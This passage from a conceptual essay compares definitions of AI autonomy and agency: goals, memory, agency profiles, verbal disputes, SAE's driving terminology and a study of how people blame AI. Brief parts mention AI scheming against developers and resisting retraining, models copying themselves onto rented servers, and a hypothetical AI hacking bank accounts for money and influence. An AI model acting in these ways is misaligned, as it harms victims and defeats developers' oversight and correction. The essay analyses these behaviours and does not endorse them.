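A system can have a goal at every moment without having one that lasts, just as a taxi has a different destination on each trip. Ruthenis accepts this, since he writes that general intelligence needs no fixed goal and can be "retargetable" towards any objective. So even if he is right, he has connected reasoning only with having a current goal, while the 2022 list requires a lasting one.

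Ruthenis's claim that general intelligence is all-or-nothing suggests that memory, adaptation and goal-keeping should arrive together and fairly suddenly, if one core produces all three. He expected something like this. Because models in 2023 were already very capable although nobody had trained them to be strongly goal-directed, he thought the first system to acquire the core might be far above human level almost at once. Since then the components have arrived separately. The length of the tasks that agents can complete has grown fairly steadily, engineers have added memory as files, and lasting learning still lags behind.

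Ruthenis could answer that no current system has the core yet. In 2023 he argued that language models adapt only in ways they learned in training. A model told that the made-up word "vulpnftj" equals −1 can work out 3 + vulpnftj, but he says it does so by filling in a blank in a ready-made procedure for variables. He also says it is very difficult to tell from outside whether a system has the core, unless the system is hopeless or superintelligent. If so, the evidence of the last three years would not refute his claim, but the claim would also be very hard to test.

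### Long tasks and wanting

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, starts from behaviour instead, and says that a system "wants" an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Wanting in this sense doesn't imply anything about feelings or inner states. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk as if it did.

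Long tasks in the real world involve surprises that no plan can list in advance. A system that switched to a new target at each surprise would rarely finish, so a system that reliably finishes long tasks must keep returning to its target. Soares considers this almost tautological. He adds that the target need not be the one the developers trained for or the user requested, so success at long tasks is evidence that a system has a goal but doesn't show which one.

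The premise about surprises is right for most large projects, but it is hard to say which system has the goal. Suppose a scaffold prompts a model every ten minutes for the best next step towards repairing some booking software, then carries out the answer. Whatever goes wrong, the whole arrangement returns to the repair, so it wants the repair in Soares's sense. The model itself might advise on replacing the software just as readily if prompted. Editing the scaffold's question changes what the whole arrangement wants.

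Readers of Soares's post raised a similar objection, which limits what he has shown. A system must keep its target for as long as the task lasts, but it can take up a different one the next day. For example, a contractor who works stubbornly on one kitchen for six weeks has no further interest in it once the owner has paid.

In a critical review of Soares's post, Byrnes agreed that the connection is real but called it obvious. An investor may regret that AI can't yet found and run a company, and someone worried about safety may be relieved that AI doesn't pursue long-term goals by itself, but both are describing the same fact. Similarly, Byrnes suggested that a system that avoids catastrophic forgetting may for the same reason be hard to train out of scheming (secretly working against its developers).

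This is one of the better arguments for a connection between memory and goals, but it depends on where a system stores them. If both are in the weights, whatever preserves a model's knowledge of French while it learns German could also preserve an unwanted goal during retraining. But an engineer can quickly change a goal written as a sentence in a file without affecting the model's French.

### A correlation between adaptability and long tasks

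Some measurements bear on the loose sense. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* starts from the hypothesis that persistence, dexterity and adaptability are separate abilities that lead to good performance on long tasks. The researchers built small, automatically generated tests of these abilities and compared agents' scores with their results on the software problems in SWE-bench. Scores on a simple adaptability test based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench results, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8.

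A correlation of 0.95 is very high, although the results are preliminary. It means that a straight line through the scores accounts for about 90% of the variation, since 0.95² is roughly 0.9. But a better model tends to do better on almost any test, so the scores could correlate even if they measure different properties. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age.

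An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one component while keeping the same model. If removing an agent's notes also makes it adapt worse within a single task, memory and adaptation depend on each other. If it does worse only on later tasks, the correlation probably comes from the general quality of the models. SWE-bench presents its problems separately, so the correlation is not evidence about goals or lessons that outlast a task.

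### The coherent novel

The argument that goals, memory and adaptation do not form one property began in the comments on *autonomy*, where a reader suggested that better memory might let GPT-3 write a coherent novel "without making it any more agentic".

A model writing a novel can keep a file on each character and check it before every scene. If a captain loses his left hand in chapter 3, the model can then avoid having him tie a knot with both hands in chapter 20. This memory gives the model no aim outside the book, and using it doesn't require a plan for chapter 21.

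Soares uses almost the same example to support the opposite conclusion. He includes a book series "with lots of foreshadowing" among the long tasks that he connects with wanting. A writer has to look back at earlier chapters to stay consistent, but foreshadowing requires arranging something early for the sake of what comes later. If the captain's ring is to identify his body in chapter 30, he has to be wearing it in chapter 3 and must not lose it in between.

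A model could keep steering a story towards the same ending by deciding on the ending, writing it in a stored outline, and loading the outline before each chapter. The outline would then work as a goal, but a narrow one that would last only until the story was finished, so it would be less than the 2022 list requires.

The reader's example therefore works for consistency but is weaker for plot, because a well-plotted novel needs at least a temporary goal. Still, a system can remember what it has written without having a goal beyond the next page, which is enough to refute the strict claim that goals, memory and adaptation form one property.

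### A person who forms no new memories

People with anterograde amnesia are an example of the reverse. They have goals but can't form lasting memories of events after their brain injury. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, which examines the relationships of three such patients, the damage can severely impair memory for events while perception, thought and movement stay essentially intact. These patients can usually hold a simple conversation if nothing distracts them. They still know what friendship involves, and many have excellent manners.

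A viral infection effectively destroyed Clive Wearing's hippocampus, a part of the brain that people need to form memories of events. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that his general knowledge was largely unaffected but he completely lost the ability to remember particular experiences.

A patient who can't form new memories after an injury can still refuse to lie because she has always valued honesty, and she can still want her children to do well, even though she will forget the conversation. Her values came from her life before the injury and, like those of a model with frozen weights, don't depend on new memories.

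But her amnesia does affect her goals. *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients* describes amnesic patients as having trouble imagining themselves in the future as well as remembering the past. If our patient decides on Monday to save for her daughter's wedding, she can't continue with that plan on Tuesday unless somebody wrote it down.

Being unable to form memories may also change how a person makes decisions. *A Neuroeconomic Theory of Mental Time Travel* presents a mathematical model in which a person attends to an event and then stores it with probability q, which is 1 for a healthy person and 0 for a patient who can form no memories. When q is low, attention is likely to be wasted, so the model predicts that the person will attend less. It also predicts more reliance on habit and less on imagining what each choice would lead to. This theory of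 human decisions would need experiments to confirm it.

People with amnesia can keep their values without forming new memories, but their long-term planning suffers along with their memory. In humans, remembering the past and imagining the future seem to draw on the same abilities. Machines don't have to work this way. AlphaZero, for example, searches through possible futures of a game but retains no memory of the previous one.

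### A learner with a new goal for each user

Learning can also occur without a persistent goal. On Monday, an AI research assistant in a public library might help a tenant fight an eviction and discover that a court database leaves out settled cases. On Tuesday, it might use that lesson to help a landlord find stronger evidence against another tenant. The assistant has memory and online learning, and its lessons carry over from one task to another, but no goal persists from one day to the next.

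Someone who thinks the three form one property can reply that the assistant has a persistent goal, which is to help whoever is asking. Whether this is true depends on what it does when that goal conflicts with the current request. Suppose the landlord asks it to free up disk space, and the disk holds the tenant's unfinished statement. An assistant with a standing goal of helping its users would try to save the statement. If it deletes the file without trying to, then "help whoever is asking" only summarizes the requests it has received, and explains no more about the assistant than a list of them would.

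The assistant also shows a gap in the argument about memory and goals. It has to decide which lessons to keep, and it can keep those that have most often led to success. That standard can't be any one person's goal, because it averages over people whose goals conflict. The engineers could also have chosen it without giving the assistant a goal of its own.

Goals, memory and adaptation are not strictly one property, because an engineer can add or remove one of them alone. But they do support one another. A goal makes memory more selective, and memory lets a system carry out a long plan. Training on long tasks will probably encourage both.

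### Profiles instead of a single score

If the components can vary separately, one can describe a system by its level on each. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, uses "agenticness" for the degree to which a system has the characteristics of an agent. Bent chose this word over "agency" because "agency" suggests acting intentionally within a social or moral setting.

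Autonomy is one of the five dimensions of agenticness, alongside environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence. Lassiter and Bent later used the same five in their survey. A system can be at a threshold, intermediate or advanced level on each dimension. Bent separates autonomy from learning because learning improves later performance, whereas autonomy keeps a system working now, including when something goes wrong.

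Bent rates a standard robot vacuum cleaner as intermediate in autonomy and temporal coherence, since it works alone, stores a map and finds its charger. It only reaches the threshold level for interaction and goals, and learning is its weakest dimension because it can't improve with experience. A language model assistant that manages a calendar and books travel is intermediate on every dimension except learning, where it is at the threshold. A single score would put the assistant ahead but hide that the two have the same level of autonomy and that both are weakest at learning.

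However, a system must count as an agent before it gets a profile. Bent requires an agent to have a measurable effect on its environment, goals that it pursues through plans of several steps, and an awareness of the environment's state that persists between interactions. Every system with a profile therefore has goals and a kind of memory. The scheme can't represent a system with complete memory but no goals, which is one of the cases that makes profiles attractive.

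The dimensions can also combine properties that ought to be separate. Bent describes temporal coherence as consistent operation over time through memory and awareness of the current state, but Lassiter and Bent's later definition also covers intent. Under the later definition, a system with a perfect memory would score lower if it abandoned its goal. An evaluator who saw only the final score couldn't tell whether memory or intent had failed.

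Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* proposes an "agency profile" with a different set of dimensions. Goal-directedness is the tendency to seek certain states in many situations. Autonomy is the ability to function without intervention by others. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world directly, planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time, and intentionality is the ability to act for reasons.

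A profile is a point in a space with five dimensions. Under Dung's rule, system A has more agency than system B only if A is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Many pairs of systems therefore can't be ranked. For example, a cat acts without being prompted and moves about in the physical world, but a chess program may plan further ahead, so neither has more agency overall.

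Dung's scheme gives a little support to the view that goals, memory and adaptation form one property. It treats goal-directedness as the basic dimension, because acting alone or affecting the world has no systematic purpose without it. A robot that chose its movements at random would act without help, but Dung would not call it an agent. The other four dimensions are independent in principle, so a system could be high on any of them and low on the rest.

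Learning falls under autonomy and planning rather than forming its own dimension. A highly autonomous system must rely more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in, and planning counts only if the system has learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching others. Memory appears only indirectly, when Dung notes that a chatbot that can't carry knowledge between conversations is severely limited in long-term planning.

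Other lists have different components. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) divides agency into intention, execution, adaptation and delimitation. In *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ranisch and Salloch (2026) mention an older list by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders that includes interactivity, autonomy and adaptability but not goals. For AI agents in medicine, Ranisch and Salloch adopt a definition of autonomy as functioning with minimal or no human intervention after deployment. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, Facal (2026) calls agency plural and dependent on context.

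This variety among the lists is a mild problem for profiles. If agency had natural parts, we would expect people who looked for them to find roughly the same ones. The lists make more sense as tools for different jobs. A hospital deciding which steps a doctor must approve needs to know about a system's independence and efficacy, but doesn't need to settle whether it acts for reasons.

### Whether there is one agent to describe

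A profile requires a single, stable system to describe. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, deny that language model agents meet this requirement. They argue that such agents struggle to satisfy any criterion of agency.

They give four conditions that something must meet before we can sensibly ask whether it is an agent. We must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings. It must remain the same agent both during a session and from one session to the next. Its descriptions and actions must not contradict one another.

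Language models make all of this difficult, according to Perrier and Bennett. They keep no record of earlier exchanges. Their answers to the same question can vary, and small changes of wording can have large effects. They receive everything as text, so a misleading description can change how they represent the world. Scaffolds that store notes help, but "memory is just another form of context", because the model reads the notes without changing. If two agents share a model and part of a memory store, it is unclear whether they are two agents or one.

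The claim about every criterion was already too strong in 2025. A language model that sends out reports every night with no human involvement meets one common criterion, independence. Dung's minimal goal-directedness is also easy to satisfy, since it requires only that attributing a goal to the system helps people predict or understand what it does.

Some of the claims about reliability have held up better than others. Perrier and Bennett wrote that "a single contradictory token can unravel the entire plan". That may still happen, but it can't be typical of the best agents, which completed software tasks in METR's 2026 tests that take skilled people many hours. They also suspected that a more stable system would have to be less versatile, but newer models are more capable than those of 2025 and also seem to keep an assigned goal better under direct pressure.

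The drift that capable models inherited from a weaker agent's record is closer to what they expected. It makes sense if the text in a model's context largely determines which agent it is.

How much this matters depends on what we count as the agent. If the agent is only the model, memory in files lies outside it, and Perrier and Bennett are right that the agent remembers nothing. If the agent is the model plus its scaffold and files, it has a state that changes and persists. Similarly, a shop can keep its reputation, debts and regular customers after all its staff have changed, and the debts are real even though they exist only in the accounts. Perrier and Bennett reply that stable legal practices hold a company together. Developers could provide something similar for AI agents, for example by giving each one its own memory store and a log of every change to it.

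On that answer, an agent's unity depends partly on how it is engineered, and Perrier and Bennett acknowledge that the size of the problem is largely an empirical question. They propose testing throughout an agent's lifetime whether it is still the same agent. A profile needs such a test because an agent that switches memory stores may keep its independence but lose the experience on which its other scores depend.

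### The components that each definition requires

The table compares definitions of autonomy and agenticness, and the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system. "Required" means a system can't meet the definition without the component. "Optional" means the definition mentions the component, or counts it towards a higher level, but doesn't require it. "Absent" means the definition doesn't include it. Memory here means keeping particular facts or events, and transfer means that what a system learns on one task affects its work on another.

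| Definition | Independence | Own choice of goals | Persistent goals | Choice by outcomes | Memory | Online learning | Transfer across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2022 list in *autonomy* | Absent | Absent | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Wooldridge and Jennings; Feng and colleagues; Ranisch and Salloch | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
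| EU AI Act | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional | Absent |
| Luck and d'Inverno | Absent | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Yamada's strong autonomy | Absent | Required | Absent | Absent | Required | Required | Absent |
| Russell and Norvig | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required | Absent |
| The 2014 forum post on desire | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
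| "Temporally coherent consequentialism in pursuit of persistent goals" | Absent | Absent | Required | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| "Long-term goal pursuit across varying tasks with online-learning of meta-strategies" | Absent | Absent | Required | Absent | Absent | Required | Required |
| Dung's autonomy | Required | Optional | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional | Absent |
| Bent's agenticness | Optional | Optional | Optional | Required | Required | Optional | Optional |

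Several entries depend on interpretation. The 2022 list never mentions choosing by outcomes, but a system has to compare the outcomes of staying and leaving to decide when its larger goals require it to leave a video game. The list requires the transfer of facts, such as that a war has ended, but doesn't clearly require the transfer of skills. Yamada's entry for online learning is based on the requirement that a system can rebuild the function that selects its actions.

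No component is required in every row. The definitions that require independence require none of the table's other components, so a system can satisfy them without a lasting goal, a memory or the ability to learn. Only the 2022 list requires persistent goals, memory and online learning together.

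## How to choose between the names

Some definitions of autonomy share no required component, so two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is autonomous. An engineer who means independence will call the payroll script autonomous, but a philosopher who means having goals of one's own will not, and more evidence about the script won't resolve their disagreement. People also use the word in disagreements that evidence could settle, so anyone choosing a name needs a way to tell when a disagreement is only about the word.

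### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. His first example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. People who agree about where the man and the squirrel were can still disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing from the squirrel's north to its east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it.

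People often can't define the words they use, so Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't depend on definitions. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a remaining disagreement that, if settled, would at least partly settle the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the world; otherwise it was probably verbal. The exception is a word so basic that the parties can't state their disagreement without it, like "good" in a language with no other moral terms. Chalmers thinks such words are rare.

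If the engineer and the philosopher stop saying "autonomous", they have nothing left to argue about, because they agree that nobody supervises the payroll script and that a clerk chose its purpose. The forum reader thought autonomy would be trivial to add to an intelligent system, while an opponent thinks it will need new methods. Without the word, they still disagree about whether a few simple additions would let a model carry a new fact through everything it does, and an experiment could show which of them is right.

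People can also agree on a word while meaning different things by it. The essay collection Read the Sequences recommends the same test for this case. People who all expect "artificial intelligence" may turn out to expect very different things when asked to describe what they expect without that term. Similarly, two managers might agree to make their company's assistant more autonomous, and then one removes the approval steps while the other adds a memory.

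For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing the word with numbered versions. Let autonomy₁ be working without human involvement and autonomy₂ be having goals of one's own. The numbers expose a mistake in this argument:

1. This delivery robot is autonomous.
2. Autonomous systems choose their own goals.
3. Therefore this robot chooses its own goals.

The first statement is true of autonomy₁ and the second of autonomy₂, so the third doesn't follow.

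Some verbal disputes are still worth having. Chalmers's examples include laws and contracts, where the meaning of a word can decide what someone owes, and words such as "torture", which carry a judgement. If a law required special insurance for "autonomous" machines, a court would have to decide which machines the word covered, even if everyone agreed on how they worked.

### Replacing a vague concept

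Once people know that a word is causing trouble, they can replace the vague concept behind it with a more exact one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on him, describes four criteria for a good replacement, all of them matters of degree:

- **Similarity:** it preserves the intended uses of the old concept.
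- **Exactness:** it has clear rules of use.
- **Fruitfulness:** it helps people state general laws or connect the subject to established theories.
- **Simplicity:** it is the simplest option among those that meet the other criteria.

The two concepts can be similar without covering the same things. The everyday concept of a fish once included whales, but biologists excluded them because the narrower concept was more useful for research.

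Before replacing a concept, one has to say which use of it matters, and this sometimes shows that one word covers two concepts, as Carnap found with "confirm". Suppose a medical test raises the probability that a patient has a disease from 1% to 20%. The result confirms the diagnosis in the sense of adding support for it, but not in the sense of making it likely, since the patient probably doesn't have the disease. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, had shown that several reasonable-looking assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap answered that some of the assumptions were about adding support and others about making something likely.

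Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear in a clearer one. For autonomy, whether the objection holds depends on what the asker wants to know. A hospital that asks whether a system is autonomous probably wants to know which steps a doctor must approve, and an exact definition of independence helps with that. Strawson's objection would be fair if someone asked whether a robot deserves the respect we owe to people who run their own lives, because they would learn very little from a count of approvals.

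Carnap's method allows several replacements for different purposes rather than a single correct one, so each name has to be judged for a particular purpose.

### The candidate names

We need a name for the eight abilities on the 2022 list. Readers already associate a meaning with each candidate name, so similarity depends on both how well the name's definition fits the list and how well the list fits that usual meaning.

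**Autonomy** means independence to most engineers and legislators, and the origin of goals to many philosophers. The list requires neither. Carnap would allow such a large change of meaning if the new concept were fruitful enough, as it was when biologists stopped classing whales as fish. A biologist who learns that an animal is a mammal can infer that it has lungs and warm blood, but an AI system's excellent memory implies little about its goals, because an engineer can add or remove either one alone. The list is also only partly exact. It sets a number for downtime but leaves it to judgement whether a system has kept the right memories.

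"Autonomy" works much better as a name for independence. That is already the word's usual meaning, the conditions for independence are fairly exact (who has to approve what, and when), and knowing whether a system meets them helps people decide where it needs oversight.

**Agency**, in the broad sense of acting in an environment, is a simple idea, but it includes robot vacuum cleaners, so it doesn't describe what the models of 2022 lacked. Feng and colleagues use the word to mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. That is closer to the entries about goals, but it doesn't require a system to remember anything from last year. Fuller accounts, such as Bent's and Dung's, divide agency into different dimensions, so a reader can't tell from the word alone which abilities to expect.

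**Lifelong learning** is the strongest candidate on exactness and fruitfulness. Researchers have defined the closely related idea of continual learning mathematically, proved results about it and run experiments, although the definition depends on a choice of reference point. The term covers roughly the six abilities that concern memory and updating. It omits the stability of goals, so a library assistant that helps a tenant one day and a landlord the next could be an excellent lifelong learner.

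**Temporally coherent consequentialism in pursuit of persistent goals.** This phrase can be made exact. Once someone specifies what an agent's preferences are about, a tester can check whether those preferences reverse, and can block the agent's usual route to a goal to see whether it finds another. But the phrase clearly requires only two of the eight abilities, awareness of the wider context and stable goals. Most readers would also need a long explanation of "coherent" and "consequentialism" before they could apply them.

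**Long-term goal pursuit across varying tasks with online-learning of meta-strategies** comes closer to the list because it includes learning as well as goals. It is also fruitful, since it suggests a definite experiment on whether an agent has learned a better rule for choosing strategies. However, the tester has to decide how to tell such a rule apart from memory, and the list doesn't clearly require one.

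None of the five names fits the whole list. The long phrases describe their conditions more specifically than "autonomy" does, since nobody will take "persistent goals" to mean approval steps. But their technical terms can still mislead readers, even specialists.

### An argument about "consequentialism"

In *Foom & Doom 2*, a 2025 post about the difficulty of aligning future AI, Byrnes wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky and some others seemed to expect a superintelligent AI to behave like a "pure consequentialist", meaning an agent whose preferences are only about the distant future.

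One commenter objected that nobody he knew had claimed that AI or rational people could care only about the distant future, noting that people spend money on theme parks. He called a preference consequentialist if consequences mainly determined the agent's actions. Byrnes had used wanting to be a good friend as an example of a preference that is not simply about the future. Under the commenter's definition, even that preference is largely consequentialist, because it involves asking whether the friend will end up better off.

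Another commenter thought that Yudkowsky had meant preferences about whole histories of the world, and suggested that Byrnes call his own sense "farfuturepumping". Byrnes was willing to consider it only if someone convinced him that "consequentialism" was misleading, because he didn't want to coin a term when an existing one fitted.

Much of this dispute is verbal by Chalmers's test. The commenter who mentioned theme parks said that his beliefs about advanced AI roughly matched Byrnes's, since both expected it to care about outcomes and other things. But two questions would remain even if nobody used the word. One is what Yudkowsky believes, which can't be separated from what he meant by his words. The other is which preferences an AI would pass on to an AI that it built. The same commenter argued that an AI that objected to murdering anyone itself might build a successor without that objection,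 whereas an AI that wanted more people to live would build one that wanted the same.

The participants handled the word "continuous" better. Byrnes was baffled that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used it to describe the change from MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games, to language models. Greenblatt explained that he meant the pace of progress, and that the two kinds of system could still differ greatly in other ways. When a reader suggested banning the word, Greenblatt agreed that this was a good approach.

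The thread shows that "consequentialism" can confuse people who have studied the subject for years. But one discussion doesn't show how often this happens or whether a new word would have prevented the confusion.

### The advice against "autonomous" cars

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their levels of autonomy from a scale for cars published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE calls the subject "driving automation", and its *J3016* (2018) lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term, along with "self-driving", "unmanned" and "robotic". The 2021 edition replaced the 2018 one but, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems with More Clarity* (2021), kept the basic framework of six levels.

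SAE avoids the word "autonomous" partly because readers would learn little from it. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that the public, state laws and the industry have used the word in different ways. SAE also prefers to name the task a machine performs instead of describing the whole vehicle. A car may have a feature that can drive it on motorways, even when its owner is steering it through a town. The term "autonomous car" doesn't make clear whether the car has such a feature or whether the feature is switched on.

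*SAE J 3016-2018 Driving Automation* (American National Standards Institute, 2018) gives a further reason, that even highly independent vehicles will rely on communication and cooperation with others. This is less convincing, because a human taxi driver relies on a dispatcher, road signs and the courtesy of other drivers, and few people would say the driver lacks autonomy.

The 2018 edition also separates driving from planning the trip. Its definition of the driving task includes steering, braking and overtaking, but excludes deciding whether, when and where to go, and by which route. The user normally makes those decisions. A system may make some of them, even choosing the destination, but in line with purposes that a user or dispatcher has set. Readers can therefore tell which decisions the machine has taken over, which they could not tell from the word "autonomous" alone.

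J3016's advice against the word "autonomous" has had limited effect outside engineering. SAE's magazine, SAE Update (2022), quotes a speaker named Nicols as saying that the standard had deprecated the term "right from day one". The first edition appeared in 2014, but the public adopted the word anyway. J3016 imposes no requirements, so nobody has to follow its vocabulary. The version that SAE published jointly with the international standards body ISO, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision.

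Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, reaches the same recommendation from the history of the word. On conveyor belts and early robot assembly lines, engineers specified both the goals and the means exactly. They began to call a system "autonomous" when it had more flexibility in the means. In the mid-2010s, large technology companies used city driving for publicity, and the word reached a public that associated it with people making free and informed decisions. Rehak prefers the term "automated driving" and thinks the same applies to all "autonomous" systems, because somebody outside the system has to set its goals and rules.

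The technical sense Rehak describes is close to what Castelfranchi called executive autonomy, so this history explains how an engineer could use the word correctly and still give the public a wrong idea, but not how many people got that idea. Rehak's general claim about goals is too strong for some later systems. The agents that Szeider ran without a task chose specific projects for themselves, although their instructions told them to explore.

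### Who people blame for a bank hack

If the word "autonomous" changes how people assign responsibility, a company could benefit from using it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (March 2026) reports experiments on a closely related question. María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado gave people in Britain and the United States short stories in which an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after an exchange with a user, Henry Brown. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much Brown and the AI each caused the losses and were to blame for them.

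In their second experiment, each participant read one of three versions. In the low-agency version, Brown tells the AI to make money by breaking into the accounts. In the medium version, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack the bank. In the high version, he mentions wanting funds for a political campaign, and the AI forms its own goal of gaining money and influence.

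| Version | AI as cause | Brown as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: Brown chooses the goal and the means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Medium: the AI chooses the means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| High: the AI chooses the goal and the means | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants assigned less responsibility to Brown and more to the AI when the AI chose the illegal method. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference, though a study with just over 50 people per group could miss a small effect. Carro and Lagnado say they recruited 159 people, but their three groups add up to 162.

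People's ratings depended on more than who made the choice. In another experiment, the AI asked Brown to make money and Brown decided to hack the bank. Participants rated him above 90 as a cause, higher than the 80 they had given the AI for the same decision.

None of this isolates the effect of a word. The stories describe different events, and it is reasonable to blame Brown less when he hasn't asked for a crime. Also, "autonomously" appears only in the medium and high versions, and only the low version calls Brown "malicious". To test the word, researchers could give everyone the medium story and replace "autonomously" with "automatically" for half of them. Any difference in ratings between the two groups would then be due to the word.

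The fifth experiment divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When these two chose the method, Brown's rating as a cause fell to 25, from 51 in the earlier experiment with a single AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over the parts. The new story also added details about how the parts worked, so the division may not fully explain the drop. Still, a company that lists the parts of its system in an accident report might make its customer look less responsible, even if it only meant to be precise.

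### One short name or several exact ones

The best argument for a single short name is that it could draw attention to abilities researchers have neglected, as nostalgebraist thought they had neglected these eight. People can search for a short name, put it in a workshop title and build a benchmark around it, which few would do with a list of eight sentences.

But research can grow without agreement on a name. Continual learning has several names, yet its researchers shared a problem clear enough to work on, and they produced definitions and experiments.

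A short name can also draw attention to the wrong part of a cluster. If a laboratory announced a benchmark for "autonomy", its designers would probably start with whatever was easiest to score, such as success on single tasks without help. A model could then get a high autonomy score while retaining nothing between tasks. Readers who knew the 2022 list would think researchers had tested memory and lasting goals, and those abilities would continue to be neglected.

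Developers have a practical reason to use narrower names than "autonomy" in safety rules, because the word covers abilities that need different tests and precautions. A model might speed up research inside a company without being able to rent servers and keep copies of itself running, and a single score for both abilities could hide a dangerous result in either. OpenAI's 2023 framework for dangerous capabilities had a category called "model autonomy", which a 2025 revision appears to have replaced with narrower categories, including one for AI that improves AI. Google DeepMind appears to have dropped "autonomy" as a separate domain that same year, while keeping its existing domain for machine learning research and development.

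Evaluators who split a term into separately named components also need to test those components together, because separate tests might not reveal what the combination can do. An agent with a lasting goal may be easy to supervise if it forgets each day's work, and an agent with a good memory may be harmless if it has no goal beyond the current request, but an agent with both could carry out a plan over several months.

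The separate names are better for a certificate, a law or a test result, because people will act on it and need to know which ability it concerns. A research programme that studies the whole cluster of abilities can use a short label if it lists the abilities alongside. "Autonomy" is a poor choice for that label because many readers already use it to mean independence. A new word would avoid the confusion, but its inventors would have to persuade other people to use it.
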